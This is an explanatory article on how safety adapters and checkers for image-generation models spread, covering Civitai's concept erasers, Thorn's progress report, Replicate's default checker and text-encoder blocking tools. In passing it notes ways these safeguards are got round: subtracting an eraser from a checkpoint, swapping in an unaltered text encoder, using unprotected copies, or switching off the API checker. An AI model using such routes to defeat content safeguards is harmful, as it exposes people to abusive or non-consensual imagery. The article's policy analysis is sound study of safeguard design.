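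How much an eraser changes unrelated subjects depends on how people load it. The original software varies the eraser's strength according to how closely the prompt matches the erased concept. If someone loads the file as an ordinary LoRA, this adjustment is off and unrelated subjects change more. Civitai trained erasers for several concepts and merged them into one, as people do with LoRAs. A merged file would probably lose some of the ability to adjust each eraser separately.

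Civitai announced in April 2024 that the technique could disable a model's ability to produce harmful content. But Ahn and Jung, who propose a rival defence, argue that existing methods, including concept removal, struggle to resist deliberate attacks without degrading harmless pictures. An eraser also removes only the concepts it was trained on. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues found that leading image models write insults and slurs inside pictures, a problem that removing nudity would not address.

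*Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) summarised what Civitai told the child-protection organisation Thorn about its use of erasers. Thorn did not audit the answers. Civitai said it applied the erasers only in its own generator, did not require them in models that people downloaded, and had not yet covered every version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the site. When Thorn asked for figures on how well the safeguards worked, Civitai supplied only the number of reports it had sent to the US clearing house for child exploitation, which was 72 in six months.

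### Who has a reason to use a safeguard

The argument that safety adapters spread less than capability adapters is that their main benefit often goes to someone other than the user. A style adapter gives its user the style, while an adapter that stops a model from generating sexual images of an actress protects her and leaves the user with slower or slightly altered pictures. If people weigh only the benefits and drawbacks to themselves, her protection doesn't affect their choice. Civitai adds to the imbalance by paying creators whose adapters people choose to use.

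The argument is weaker for people who would suffer if a safeguard were missing, such as a company that can lose customers, suppliers or a lawsuit when its generator makes an illegal picture. Companies also filter images for their own purposes. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* documents an explicit-image detector in a tool for preparing training data. An explicit-image detector was the most downloaded model in a 2025 census of Hugging Face, which shows that people can share a safeguard on a very large scale.

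That detector is a complete model, though, not an adapter. Its success shows that people want to check images, not that they want to limit what their own models can make. Automated downloads may also inflate its download count.

Other shared safeguards are also separate checkers. hfmlsoc's *ncii-guard-v02* flags requests to edit photographs into non-consensual sexual images. *ComfyUI Junior Prompt Safety Classifier (v0.7 Draft)* checks prompts for image generators meant for children and families. It had 32 downloads in the month before 18 August 2026, so safeguards released as separate checkers aren't always widely used.

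No systematic comparison seems to exist between downloads of safety adapters and of ordinary adapters for the same base model. The closest pair is *EasyNegative* and Safe Helper (Minor), two negative embeddings for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Civitai, but only *EasyNegative* improves the user's own pictures. It had nearly 600,000 downloads by January 2025. The 1.4 million figure for Safe Helper (Minor) counts images to which Civitai added it, so it doesn't measure how many people chose it. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of the copy in *InjectableResource*.

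A fair comparison would match adapters by base model, release date and the uploader's following, then count downloads over the same months. It would also have to separate automatic use from deliberate use, because one company's default could make a safeguard look popular even if the people using it didn't know they were.

### Defaults, rules, liability and bundling

A safeguard can spread by being on by default, even if no one's preferences change. Replicate's *Safety checking* explains that the company turns on a checker for people who use SDXL, Flux or any of their fine-tuned versions through its website. The checker examines images for nudity and violence, so it doesn't need to be compatible with the model's weights and can cover fine-tuned versions that its maker never saw. Developers who use Replicate's API can turn it off, for example because it blocks harmless images.

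Hosting rules can make a safeguard harder to avoid. Civitai told Thorn that it limited some models to its own generator, where filters and erasers apply. Users can't download those models, so they can't run them without these safeguards. Portnoff recommends that Civitai also require safeguards in downloadable models where necessary. Those safeguards would apply to people who leave the model unchanged, but someone with the eraser file could subtract the eraser from the checkpoint, and anyone could use an unprotected copy from another site.

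A rule could instead require tests before a model goes online. Civitai already asks contributors to ensure their models don't tend to produce photorealistic images of minors. The maker of *AIGen Safeguard Tool*, who had published explicit versions of the video model LTX 2, objected that contributors can't test this without risking creating illegal material. Africa and colleagues designed their detector, which reads a model's weights, for this problem. In 2024, Civitai told Thorn it lacked the hardware to test every upload by generating images.

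Liability and commercial pressure have had more visible effects. OctoML added its filter after reporters exposed what its servers were producing, and payment companies pushed Civitai to ban likeness adapters. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), an article by Civitai preserved on a mirror site, says the company added several moderation categories in April 2025 to satisfy payment processors. In October it launched Civitai Green, a version of the site that accepts cards through Stripe, and it credits its moderation system for the deal.

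That article mentions the erasers only when it describes the system at the start of 2025. The current measures it lists are text and image scanning, detection of real people, and human review. Civitai doesn't say whether it stopped using erasers, but it complains that its older rule-based system took days to update. Commercial pressure can therefore increase the use of safeguards without spreading safety adapters, because a company may find a scanner easier to change.

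Bundling a safeguard with a model is one way to reach people who run models at home. *AIGen Safeguard Tool* alters a text encoder so that chosen words no longer produce the concepts they name, whatever adapters someone loads on the image or video model. Its maker acknowledges that people can swap in an ordinary encoder, and suggests distributing the altered one inside an all-in-one file to make this harder. The tool was tested on harmless concepts such as pizza, not on abuse material. In these tests, LTX 2 often still generated a bicycle after the tool had blocked the word, because the rest of the prompt mentioned riding and pedals.

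A developer could also build the safeguard into something people already want, such as an adapter that speeds up generation. Users would then load the eraser to get the speed. This would work best against accidental misuse, since anyone who wanted the erased concept could choose another speed adapter.
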